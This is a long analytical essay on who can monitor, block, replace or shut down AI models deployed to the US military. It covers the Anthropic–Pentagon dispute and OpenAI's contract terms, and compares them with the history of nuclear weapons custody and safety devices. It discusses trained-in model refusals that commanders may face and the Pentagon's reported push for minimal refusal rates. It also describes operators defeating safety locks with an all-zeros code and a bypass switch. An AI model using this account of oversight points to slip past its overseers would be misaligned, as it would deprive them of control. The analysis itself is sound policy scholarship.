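Suppose an intelligence analyst asks a model to summarise a stack of reports. The request goes first to a gateway, software that checks whether the analyst has a valid account. A classifier may then screen the request. A server that holds the model's weights in memory produces the answer, another classifier may screen the answer, and a log records the exchange. Each step gives somebody a way to intervene. Whoever runs the gateway can lock out one analyst or all of them, and whoever runs the classifiers can block a type of request without changing the model. The server's administrators can load different weights or turn the machine off. Anyone who can read the log can see what the analyst has been doing.

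A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests. This behavior is stored in the weights, so it can prevent some uses even on computers the developer can't access, but the developer has to choose which uses to block before delivering the model.

Deployments differ in who runs these steps. The developer can give the weights to the customer or a contractor, or it can host the model in a cloud, where the customer sends requests to software the developer controls. A unit can also carry a model into the field on a device, perhaps with no outside connection.

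| Who can... | Customer or contractor holds the weights | Developer hosts the model in a cloud | Model on a device in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| See how people use it | Customer and contractor; the developer only if they share the logs | Customer; developer, as far as the contract and secrecy rules allow | The unit; others only once the device reconnects or comes back |
| Block a request | Customer or contractor, with their own filters | Developer, with its filters; customer, by limiting accounts | The unit, or whoever set up the device's filters beforehand |
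| Replace the model | Customer or contractor, but they need the developer to train its next version | Developer, usually after the customer approves the new version | Whoever can reach the device, in person or over a network |
| Shut it down | Customer or contractor | Developer, cloud operator or customer | Whoever has the device |
| Example | Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified service, by OpenAI's account | Google's air-gapped appliance |

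The customer can also change what a model does without changing its weights. The Pentagon and its contractors write the standing instructions sent with each request, and they decide which databases and equipment the model connects to. A model that summarises reports can become part of a weapon if a contractor feeds the model's answers into that weapon.

A model is hardest to recall when it runs on a device in the field, but the largest models are the least likely to run on a small device. A model with one trillion one-byte weights needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. A drone with a 64-gigabyte computer could hold about a sixteenth of it, whereas a model with 8 billion weights would fit easily. These sizes are illustrative, but armed forces already run smaller systems on devices in the field. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* mentions a New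 York Times report from August about fully autonomous drones that run machine-learning software on Nvidia chips. Headquarters cannot switch off such a drone if it loses its radio link.

### What Anthropic could not do

The best evidence about remote access is Anthropic's account of Claude's deployment, which the government did not rebut in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. According to the court, Anthropic provides the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, and afterwards cannot view the prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the model.

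A deployed Claude model is also static, meaning its weights don't change as people use it. A company can patch ordinary software by changing a few lines of code, but Anthropic has to train a new model, which then replaces the old one completely.

Anthropic knows little about what the military does with Claude. On the first day of the Iran war, an American air strike killed 120 schoolchildren. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike, he said he did not know.

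The California evidence means that Anthropic can't interrupt an operation, which should reassure commanders but worry safety engineers. Suppose Anthropic discovers that Claude often confuses two systems of map coordinates. It can warn the Pentagon and train a better version, but it can't correct the copies on the classified network, and it doesn't know which units rely on them for coordinates. The fault will remain unless the Pentagon's administrators act.

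Static weights rule out the "drift" that Michael feared, but they don't guarantee steady performance, because battlefield conditions change. If an enemy introduces a new vehicle or starts painting its trucks like ambulances, a model that did well in spring may do badly in autumn with the same weights. The Pentagon will eventually need a new version, which only the developer can train.

### What the developer controls in the next version

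The D.C. Circuit relied on that need when it reasoned that Anthropic regains control with each new version. The judges quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who said training on general principles makes Claude balance "helpfulness against harm avoidance" and respect privacy and political freedom. A customer can ask for a list of the tasks Anthropic has disabled outright, but no list can cover every request that a general principle will lead a model to refuse.

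Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes a passage in which the majority also took up Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". According to the California evidence, Anthropic could not cause such a failure during an operation. But a refusal that Anthropic had trained into the model months earlier might look almost the same to the officers running the operation.

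Both courts can be right about control because they described different moments. Suppose the Pentagon installs version A in January. From then on, Anthropic can't change it or switch it off. In July the company offers version B, which is better at most tasks but declines to rank targets. The Pentagon can test B, reject it and keep A. At first it loses little by doing so, but after another year, with adversaries using much newer models, it may lose a great deal. Anthropic still can't stop A, but its bargaining position improves as A ages, unless another supplier offers something as good as B.

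This control is too slow and too blunt to stop a particular raid, and testing may expose how the developer has used it. Before approving a new Claude model, the Pentagon and the cloud companies give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with a baseline and with human responses. Whether they would catch an unwanted refusal depends on how rare it is. If a new version wrongly refuses one request in 1,000, the chance that 500 test prompts will produce at least one refusal is:

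**1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39, or 39 percent**

About 3,000 prompts would raise the chance to 95 percent. Extra prompts would not help if the refusal occurs only in a situation the testers never think to simulate. The same arithmetic applies to rare and dangerous mistakes, so commanders worried about refusals and engineers worried about errors both have reason to want longer tests.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's safety stack and its security-cleared engineers and researchers would let it intervene much sooner. OpenAI says it supplies the Pentagon only through a cloud and can update the classifiers itself, so during an operation it could start blocking requests that it had allowed the day before. It does not put its models on "edge devices", computers at the point of use such as those inside drones. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. OpenAI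 could terminate the contract if the government violated it.

The contract restricts the Pentagon less than the software might. It forbids using the models to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to these laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published passage gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, January 2023, but none for the "Department policy" that determines where human control is required. The president has since ordered a revision of the military's AI guardrails. The March additions include a firmer limit. In them, the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

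OpenAI also argues that a cloud service cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon would need a model on board. The argument is good for a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio. It is weaker for a weapon with a working link, which could receive its targets from a model in a data centre. In that case, OpenAI would have to rely on its classifiers or staff to prevent the use.

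Outsiders can check little of this. The contract papers that The Intercept obtained by suing the Pentagon confirm that OpenAI's engineers may work with combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. They also contain a section headed "System Oversight", which might show what OpenAI can see or block, but the government redacted all of it. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but that doesn't prove much because The Intercept was still waiting for the documents on those companies' classified deployments.

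### The "minimal refusal rates" document

The phrase "minimal refusal rates" appears in P00003, an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 contract. A separate document that both sides signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI accepted P00003 that day. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft.

OpenAI, which calls the document a draft, says it rejected the wording and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company "has never agreed" to such a requirement.

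The government's account changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had approached OpenAI. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide in Michael's office, said the document might be a draft, but could not explain why the Pentagon had released it. Days later the lawyer said that it "was not the final version". Finally, a Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. That could be true even if an earlier contract had included the phrase, a possibility that OpenAI's own denial rules out.

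The papers are good evidence that the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses. The February 6 signature and the lawyer's first answer suggest that OpenAI agreed, although later statements from both parties suggest that it did not. The signed text of P00003 would settle whether it did, but the Pentagon had promised that text without giving a date. In the contract update of February 27, the government blacked out everything under the corresponding heading.

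Even a model that hardly ever refuses could be deployed with strict filters, and OpenAI says it does not supply models without safety training. But it matters where the restrictions are, because refusals trained into the weights still work if somebody copies the model to another network, while a classifier works only as long as OpenAI, or someone with the same aims, runs it.

### Suppliers that cut off a customer

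Companies have cut off armed forces from services they run. In August 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli military intelligence agency Unit 8200 was storing an enormous number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft stored or processed its data. Microsoft began a review, and on September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the review supported parts of The Guardian's report. Microsoft relied on its own business records for the review because its privacy commitments barred it from listening to the recordings.

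The cut-off had a limited effect. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first story and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Smith's announcement came seven weeks after that story. Microsoft had also said that May that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, and Anthropic was in much the same position with Claude.

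Ukrainian forces depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In 2022, Musk refused an emergency request to activate coverage near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack with sea drones. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk said that he had told engineers to switch off coverage there during the attack, but Isaacson corrected his account after Musk replied that it had never been on. The refusal still mattered to the attack, but Musk had declined to extend a service rather than withdrawn one.

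Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a cut in Starlink coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. The cut reportedly affected areas including part of the Kherson region, and troops lost contact with their drones. Reuters relied on people familiar with the order, and SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The New York Times reported that in 2023 the Pentagon agreed to buy several hundred terminals for Ukraine under a deal that let the Pentagon decide where they would work.

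Neither company was supplying a frontier model of its own, but a developer that hosts its model has the same kind of switch. A military customer that notices the switch will probably respond as Unit 8200 and the Pentagon did, by moving to another supplier or buying control of the switch.

### Removing Claude

Officials with full power to switch off a model can still find it hard to do so. After Trump's order of February 27, civilian agencies quickly removed Claude. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access, Homeland Security officials ordered firewall blocks, and the Treasury had no Anthropic models left by the end of the following week, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The health department also disabled Claude, but told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

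The Pentagon had more dependencies and up to 180 days to deal with them. The military and intelligence agencies had been using Claude through Palantir for about 15 months, since November 2024, according to the California court's March decision (reproduced online as *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*). Trump's order threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out. In its emergency motion to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by requiring the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using it.

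The military used Claude in the bombing of Iran for tasks including "target identification", according to a March Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept. The commanders may not have been defying the president, because his order gave the Pentagon time to phase Claude out. But the phase-out period shows that officials thought losing Claude at once would be worse than keeping it.

The time needed to replace a model depends on how deeply it is built into other systems. To replace one in a chat window, administrators need little more than an approved substitute. If the model is part of a larger system, engineers also have to rewrite the instructions that suited the old model, check that other software can read the new model's answers, and test the whole system again. Staff then have to learn how the new model fails. Claude was part of one such system, Palantir's Maven, which the Pentagon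 uses to analyse intelligence.

Adding models took months even on GenAI.mil, an approved Pentagon chat platform for unclassified work. In December 2025, officials said that other companies' models would soon join Google's Gemini there. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok arrived on August 31, 2026.

In early June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on the classified networks, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On September 10, about a week after the 180 days ran out, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" had moved. Vincent reported him saying that all the Maven and Palantir work had switched "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The removal seems to have finished roughly on Michael's schedule.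 In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools and had had to move to other models.

Michael's 90 percent was a spoken estimate, and he did not say whether he was counting systems, users or requests. Complete removal is also hard to define. Contractors used Anthropic's technology "to various degrees", in the California court's words, to make products they sell to the government. Deleting Claude from a network also does not remove code it helped write.

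It is also unclear how much the military lost by switching. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster, but he had led the campaign to replace Claude. Another US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official mainly blamed features missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build agents, so the remark is weak evidence of which model is best.

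An order to stop Claude on safety grounds would have met the same obstacle. If testers had found in March that the model misidentified targets, commanders could have banned that one use within hours, but their staff would have had to go back to slower methods in the middle of a war. Having several suppliers, as Michael wants, would also help a safety engineer who asks for a halt, because a commander loses much less by stopping one model if the staff can switch to another the same day.

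## How nuclear weapons experts lost custody and pressed for safety devices

The armed forces had relied on Claude for less than two years when Trump ordered its removal, which is too short a time to show what usually happens to technical experts once commanders depend on what they have built. The record on nuclear weapons is much longer, and the US government has declassified a good deal of it. In 1946 Congress gave custody of the country's atomic bombs to a civilian agency, which also oversaw the laboratories that designed them. By 1967 the armed forces held every finished weapon. Some of the laboratories' engineers then spent years trying to fix or retire bombs they had designed but no longer controlled.

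### The Atomic Energy Commission's bombs

The Atomic Energy Commission had five full-time civilian members and was responsible for developing, making and keeping nuclear weapons. The president could order it to deliver weapons to the armed forces. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 governed custody, meaning physical access to the weapons, and not the decision to use them (The President and the Bomb, *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*). Still, commanders could not use weapons they did not have. Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* traces the American form of assertive control to this act.

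Supporters of the law hoped civilian control would win the cooperation of scientists, and they thought such a weapon belonged with civilians who answered directly to the president. Safety was not Congress's main reason for acting, but custody gave the experts some practical authority, because they could inspect and test the bombs and use what they found to improve the design.

The armed services soon asked for custody of the bombs, and the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) records the arguments on both sides. General Lewis Brereton told the commission in November 1947 that the armed forces could always be ready to use the bombs only if they had custody of them. General Kenneth Nichols added that crews needed to handle and repair a weapon before they could rely on it in battle. He warned that when two authorities control one function,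 "there is room for failure to act".

Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, answered that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. Engineers had to keep examining them to make sure they worked and to find improvements, and he doubted that military staff could learn to do this. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, refused to give way. In July 1948, a month after the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked President Truman to overrule him.

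Truman sided with the commission. In a public statement on July 24 (Truman Library, 1948), he said that recent progress had vindicated the public's faith in "the principle of civilian control". His letter to Forrestal also gave practical reasons, saying that custody was closely tied to weapons research and that the existing arrangements were efficient. By Forrestal's account, Truman also said he might reconsider after the autumn elections, so politics probably influenced his decision too.

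### Custody passes to the armed forces

Bradbury's technical argument lasted about two years, because experts can't claim for long that only they can look after a system if the customer's staff are learning to do it beside them. After Truman's refusal, the service chiefs told their joint nuclear weapons organisation to train enough people to take over the bombs if a president ever agreed. By 1950 it had about 1,500 trained people, who were doing most of the inspection and maintenance under the commission's supervision. One storage site had roughly 500 military personnel and 11 people from the commission.

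The Korean War then provided a reason to move the bombs. Each bomb's nuclear core came in a separate capsule, so crews could store the rest of the weapon elsewhere. In 1950 Truman let the armed forces keep the non-nuclear parts in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers, which would free scarce transport aircraft in a crisis. The commission kept the capsules in the United States.

In the spring of 1951 Truman also released a small number of capsules for storage on Guam. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, somehow learned of the military's request and called the White House. By the time Dean got there on April 6, Truman had already decided. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history, calls this "a break in civilian custody".

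Under President Eisenhower, the military gained custody of many more weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that commanders would use most of their weapons in the first days of a war, so they needed to have them beforehand. Spreading the weapons out would also make it harder for an enemy to destroy them. Eisenhower agreed, but in 1955 he made an exception for weapons above 600 kilotons, about 40 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The commission would keep custody of these even on military bases, so it had to send custodians to bomber bases and ships.

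The exception caused trouble almost immediately. A crew could not insert the capsule without the custodian's approval, so a bomber escaping an attack might take off with an incomplete weapon and have to land before it could strike. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson thought the arrangement served "no real purpose" and complained that even a well-disguised civilian aboard a ship might reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying.

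The commission responded to these complaints by appointing military officers as its custodians, first on ships and then, from February 1957, at every base with large weapons. Base commanders now guarded their own bombs on the commission's behalf, so its custody was only a formality. In February 1959 Eisenhower transferred custody of all weapons at military bases, large and small, to the armed forces, which then held about 82 percent of the stockpile. The stockpile had grown from 13 weapons in 1947 to more than 12,000.

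The commission could still influence the transfer of the remaining weapons, but only because they were in its stores. In his last days in office, Eisenhower ordered it to hand over more weapons. On February 7, 1961, its acting chairman told the new president, John F. Kennedy, that the commission would wait until he had reviewed the order. The commission was worried about sending more weapons to Europe and about losing civilian control. The Joint Chiefs protested, although they lost little because of production delays. The commission won a delay of about three months and a partial change to the plan, which Kennedy approved in May without the weapons meant to support allied forces.

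The commission's own chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed the final transfer. By 1966 the commission was due to keep only about 1,800 weapons, or 6 percent of the stockpile, and giving them up would save 36 posts and $293,000 a year. President Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967.

Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric had told Kennedy that these transfers did not erode civilian control. He had a good case, since elected presidents authorised every transfer and a civilian also headed the Pentagon. But the commission's experts lost the ability to withhold a weapon. They nearly always lost to the argument that weapons had to be ready for use, which became stronger as the time for a decision fell from hours to minutes.

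### The loss of an adviser

Scientists also lost influence as advisers. In October 1949 the commission's General Advisory Committee, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, for both technical and moral reasons. Truman ordered the work to go ahead three months later.

In 1954 the commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing. Nichols, by then the commission's general manager, had drawn up the charges, which included Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Without a clearance, Oppenheimer could no longer advise on secret work. Officials had silenced an adviser, but they had not removed a veto, because the committee had never had the power to stop the bomb. The Department of Energy voided the decision in 2022, long after Oppenheimer's death.

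### A lock in place of a guard

By 1960, American bombs were loaded on allied aircraft in Europe that could take off within 15 minutes. The law required the bombs to stay in American custody, and the Pentagon argued that having an American custodian stand by was enough. Representative Chet Holifield accepted this argument while the aircraft was on the ground, but not "after the wheels are up".

Holifield sat on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme for Congress. In late 1960 he took a group of its members to Europe to inspect the weapons. They reported that the Pentagon had failed to keep Congress informed, and they seriously doubted that the Pentagon's alert procedures were legal. They also asked the Pentagon to install a permissive action link on every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe.

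A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Before these locks existed, if a weapon did not have to be ready quickly, its custodian could hold back a vital part, such as the plug that completed the arming circuit. Installing that part took too long for aircraft on 15-minute alert. With a coded lock, a crew could keep a complete bomb loaded and ready, but could not set it off until a higher authority sent the code. The lock eased the conflict between "always" being able to use a weapon when ordered and "never" having it used without authority, but it made the crew depend on a message getting through.

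Kennedy ordered the locks on June 6, 1962. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) covers all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, including those for American forces. Although the legal problem had concerned only the allies, Kennedy was also restricting his own commanders. According to the Department of Defense history, the Pentagon had "won its battle for custody" but would soon "lose the war for control of nuclear weapons". Control passed to the president and his appointees rather than to the commission, and the engineers who developed the locks did not keep the codes.

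Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and land-based missiles, was outside the NATO order and resisted the locks. Its officers worried that a missing code or a broken radio link could stop a launch that the president had ordered. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that in August 1963 the Pentagon put off a decision on locks for the Minuteman missile until it had a feasibility report. Minuteman eventually got a coded lock.

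Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had then set the code to eight zeros and kept it that way until 1977. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile. Blair recalled a checklist that told crews to make sure the dials showed only zeros. That instruction could fit either account, because zeros might have been the code or just where crews left the dials. If Blair was right, the operators had made the lock useless without removing it.

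### The one-in-a-billion standard

A coded lock is meant to stop unauthorized people from setting off a weapon, but fire or a stray electric current can also set one off. In January 1966 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs broke up over Palomares in Spain, and two years later another crashed near Thule in Greenland. In both accidents conventional explosives inside the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

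In March 1968 Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official, set numerical limits on the chance of an unintended nuclear detonation. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reprints them. The chance could be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal storage and handling, and no more than one in a million per accident, such as a fire or crash.

The first limit sounds extremely strict, but it applies to each weapon separately. For a stockpile of 30,000 weapons that all just met it, the chance of at least one detonation over their lifetime would be about:

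**30,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000**

That is about one chance in 33,000. Under the second limit, just 30 accidents, at one in a million each, would add as much risk as the normal handling of all 30,000 weapons over their lifetimes, so accidents were the main concern.

These numbers were design targets, and no one could confirm them by testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that the chance of detonation in a crash is below one in a million, engineers would need about 3 million crashes without a detonation. They had to rely instead on calculations, whose results depended on what was left out. Walske's limits applied only when the bomb received no electrical signals except a few specified ones. A bomb could therefore meet the standard on paper even if a stray current from its aircraft could flip the switch that prepared it to fire.

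In July 1968, William Stevens took charge of a new nuclear safety department at Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001), Stevens recalls that he distrusted the "miniscule and unsupportable" probabilities that the Pentagon's contractors produced. He and a colleague at Sandia's California branch agreed not to include such numbers in their safety analyses. He wanted weapons designed so that engineers could predict how they would behave in an accident.

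The design that Sandia developed by 1972 puts the parts that fire the bomb inside a protected region. Electricity can reach them only through two switches called strong links. One closes when it receives a particular coded signal, which a stray current is very unlikely to imitate. The other closes when it senses the motion of a real flight, such as the right trajectory or spin. The region also contains a weak link, a part that fails early in a fire and permanently breaks the circuit, so the bomb should become unable to detonate before the heat can damage the strong links.

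Stevens's department had no power to stop anything. He insisted that responsibility for safety lay with the project engineers and their managers, up to Sandia's president. His staff developed and argued for new safety ideas and gave advice, but they did not certify that a weapon was safe, and he writes that he never asked them to act as police.

### The Fowler letter

New designs did not make the thousands of bombs already in service any safer. Robert Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, reviewed those bombs and concluded that engineers could no longer presume the weapons were safe. When his case went to Sandia's senior managers in February 1974, several opposed it. They feared that fixing old bombs would imply that Sandia had been wrong about safety for years, and they preferred to wait for new bombs to replace them.

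Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, was persuaded, and on November 15, 1974, he wrote to Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the commission's military division. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985) reprints the letter. Fowler explained that designers had expected most of the bombs to spend long periods in storage and only short periods in transit. From the early 1960s, however, many sat on aircraft that were ready for war. Charred plastic or melted solder might carry current around their safety devices, and stray voltages might operate the devices directly. He mentioned "many" incidents in which a fault had already affected a bomb's arming switch.

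Fowler asked the commission to retire seven kinds of weapon or refit them with two independent safety devices. The seven included the W69 warhead on the Short-Range Attack Missile (SRAM-A), which bombers carried. He wanted newer bombs to replace several other types. He expected all this to take about a decade.

Fowler wrote to the right office, but the commission was about to close. Congress abolished it from January 1975 and transferred its weapons work to a new energy agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Stevens thinks the agency's role in nuclear safety decisions then declined seriously. He recalls that one Army official blocked a joint agreement by repeatedly refusing to approve it, and that the responsible Pentagon office cut its nuclear safety staff from three officers to one. Stevens had taken part in these disputes himself, but he writes that he saw no sign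 of a conspiracy.

By March 1979 the Pentagon had accepted the goal of a safer stockpile "in principle". It agreed to only two of the refits that the energy department proposed, asked for more study of ten other weapon systems and wanted to leave out another 17. It preferred to replace old weapons, and would consider refits only if they did not interfere with the production of new ones. But the government had already cancelled the B77, a new bomb that Fowler had counted on to replace several old ones, in December 1977 because it cost too much. A rival laboratory blamed the new safety devices for the cost, while later reviews attributed it to the large number of new technologies in the bomb.

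### A bomb with a bypass

A dispute over the B61-5 bomb is better documented than the one about zeros, and it shows how operators can weaken a safety device. The B61-5 reached production in late 1977 and was the first bomb to include most of Sandia's improvements. The Air Force wanted to carry it on the F-4, an older fighter-bomber that lacked the equipment to send the coded signal, so it had required Sandia to put a switch on the outside of the bomb that bypassed one of the two safety devices.

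Under the proposed safety rules, crews would leave the switch in the bypass position while the aircraft was on alert. On December 23, 1977, Sandia objected that this would remove the protection against electrical faults in the F-4, and that there was no clearly compelling operational need to do so. The F-4 had a record of such faults, and one of them had operated a safety part in a bomb.

Officials at the energy department's headquarters apparently took offence. They told Sandia to stop sending comments directly to Washington. Sandia could still object, but its comments now had to go through a regional office, which would combine them with its own and try to resolve the issues first.

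The civilian commission had also maintained that safety rules required its "concurrence", while the Pentagon thought "coordination" was enough, meaning that it had to consult the commission but did not need its consent. The secretary of defense could in any case approve rules temporarily without concurrence when he judged a deployment "operationally necessary", which is when commanders would most want a weapon.

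### Congress, the press and a missile

Peurifoy and his colleagues kept looking for people who would listen. They gave what they called burned board briefings, using a scorched circuit board to show how charred plastic can conduct electricity. The briefings reached more than 5,000 people between 1975 and 1990, according to a timeline in *Case study reducing catastrophic risk from inside the US*.

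Official reviewers began to agree with them. In 1985 a presidential task group noted that engineers had identified ways to make the stockpile safer back in 1973, and found it "distressing" that the first modifications began only in 1984. In 1988 a review that Gordon Moe led for the energy department concluded that attention to safety had waned and that the potential for an accident would remain unacceptably high until officials resolved the known problems.

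The SRAM-A stayed on alert until people outside the departments got involved. In 1989 Peurifoy briefed Senator John Glenn, who raised the matter with the secretary of energy. In 1990 The Washington Post published articles about the dangers, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney removed the missile from the alert bombers, more than 15 years after Fowler's letter. In a tribute to Peurifoy, Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019) wrote that it took twelve years of effort, two high-level reviews and one journalist's exposé before the last weapons he thought unsafe were gone.

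Congress had also asked for an independent review, and a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell reported to the House Armed Services Committee in December 1990. The panel was worried that people had known about serious problems for at least a decade without attending to them. It also found that the two standing groups concerned with each weapon's safety always had a chairman from the service that would use the weapon. Most members usually reported to that service too, which created what the panel called career conflicts of interest.

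The panel wanted "red teams", groups of engineers and officers who had not worked on a weapon and would look for flaws in it. The teams would be able to take unresolved disagreements directly to the secretaries of defense and energy. In any dispute, the weapon's supporters would have to prove it safe. But the panel left the decision to stop a weapon to senior officials rather than the red teams.

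The panel was also cautious about the Navy's new Trident II missile, whose warheads used ordinary explosive and sat close to a rocket motor with fuel that could detonate. Insensitive explosive is far less likely to go off in a crash or fire, but it delivers only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs about 50 percent more of it. The panel called this a tough choice and asked for a policy review. A later report to Congress, *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, graded the safety of every weapon in the stockpile from A to D, which gave members a simple way to compare the weapons.

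### Defeat or a late victory

The record supports those who expect experts to lose control. The Atomic Energy Commission held all US nuclear weapons in 1947 and none in 1967. After that, engineers who thought a deployed bomb was unsafe had to persuade the military to change it, and the military mostly put off the expensive changes.

The engineers eventually got much of what they wanted on safety, but it took longer for weapons already in service. Sandia's safety department started work in 1968, and by about 1972 its strong and weak links had become the standard approach for new designs. For the SRAM-A, which was already in service, it took more than 15 years of argument. Sandia could decide how to build a new bomb, subject to what the Air Force would accept, but it could not recall an old one. An AI developer likewise cannot recall copies of its model that are already on a classified network.

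The engineers succeeded in 1990 partly because the Cold War was ending, which made taking a missile off alert a much smaller sacrifice than it would have been in 1980. Without that change, the briefings might have gone on for years, so the success does not prove that good arguments win in the end. But the engineers' work mattered too. When senators, reporters and the Drell panel began to ask questions, the engineers had a documented case and a tested remedy ready.

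No one can say how much danger the delay caused, either. The sceptics at Sandia and the Pentagon may have been right that the old bombs were safe enough, but the fact that no American accident has ever produced a nuclear explosion is weak evidence for this. Even if each of 30 accidents had been 1,000 times as likely to cause a nuclear explosion as the 1968 standard allowed, there would have been about a 97 percent chance that none did.

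### Differences from AI

The US government owned the nuclear weapons from the start, and Congress could decide which agency kept them. No private company owned the designs, refused a contract or faced exclusion as a security risk. When the Atomic Energy Commission lost custody, the weapons passed from one part of the government to another. A company that gives up control of an AI model, however, may be giving a government power it never had.

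Bombs are also physical objects that somebody can count, lock up or send back to the factory, and the commission knew how many existed and where they were. A model's weights are a file, and keeping the original gives no control over copies.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so locks and strong links seldom hindered anyone, but the engineers also had very little evidence about accidents. Evidence about a model's errors is much easier to collect, because engineers can give a model 3 million test prompts, an impossible number of bombs to burn. The prompts cover only situations the engineers think to simulate.

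The greatest difference between nuclear weapons and frontier AI may be how long each stays in use. Bombs stayed in service for decades, so a warning heeded 15 years late could still get a dangerous weapon removed. Peurifoy could spend most of his career making the same case about the same bombs. A frontier model may be out of date within a year or two. If its engineers needed even a tenth of those 15 years to be heard, the armed forces might already have replaced the model with a version that had different faults.

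## Technical offices that kept the power to withhold approval

The Atomic Energy Commission lost custody of its bombs, but one of its offices, Naval Reactors, kept its authority over the reactors that power the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers, and still has it. In 1963, after a submarine sank, the Navy gave other engineers the power to hold back submarines that might flood, and they have kept that power too. Both cases show that technical offices can keep their authority after operators come to depend on a system. NASA and the Navy's destroyers in Japan also had reviews and certificates, but shuttles still launched and ships still sailed on missions that ended in fatal accidents.

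### Naval Reactors

Hyman Rickover, a naval officer, founded the office in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years, according to a later director (Bowman 2003, *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*). He held posts in both the Navy and the commission, so anyone in the Navy who wanted to overrule him also had to deal with a civilian agency.

When Rickover retired in 1982, President Reagan wrote this arrangement into Executive Order 12344, which appears in Title 50 of the U.S. Code. Under the order, one person directs nuclear propulsion for both the Navy and the Department of Energy, which inherited the commission's work. The director must have a technical background in the field and can go directly to the secretary of either department. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the director's eight-year term a minimum, but the two secretaries can shorten or extend it if they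 both agree.

A later president could have revoked the executive order, so in 1984 Congress provided that it would remain in force "until changed by law". Congress re-enacted that provision in December 2025 (now in the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025)). The present director, Admiral William Houston, was in the first year of his term in May 2024, so his term should outlast the Trump administration. A president could still remove him by persuading both secretaries, whom the president appoints. The law therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, for elected leaders to overrule the office.

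The director of Naval Reactors supervises the design, construction, testing and maintenance of the reactors, and sets and enforces their safety standards. The order does not mention a power to call a ship back to port. The fleet runs its ships from day to day, but it must stay within operating limits that Naval Reactors sets.

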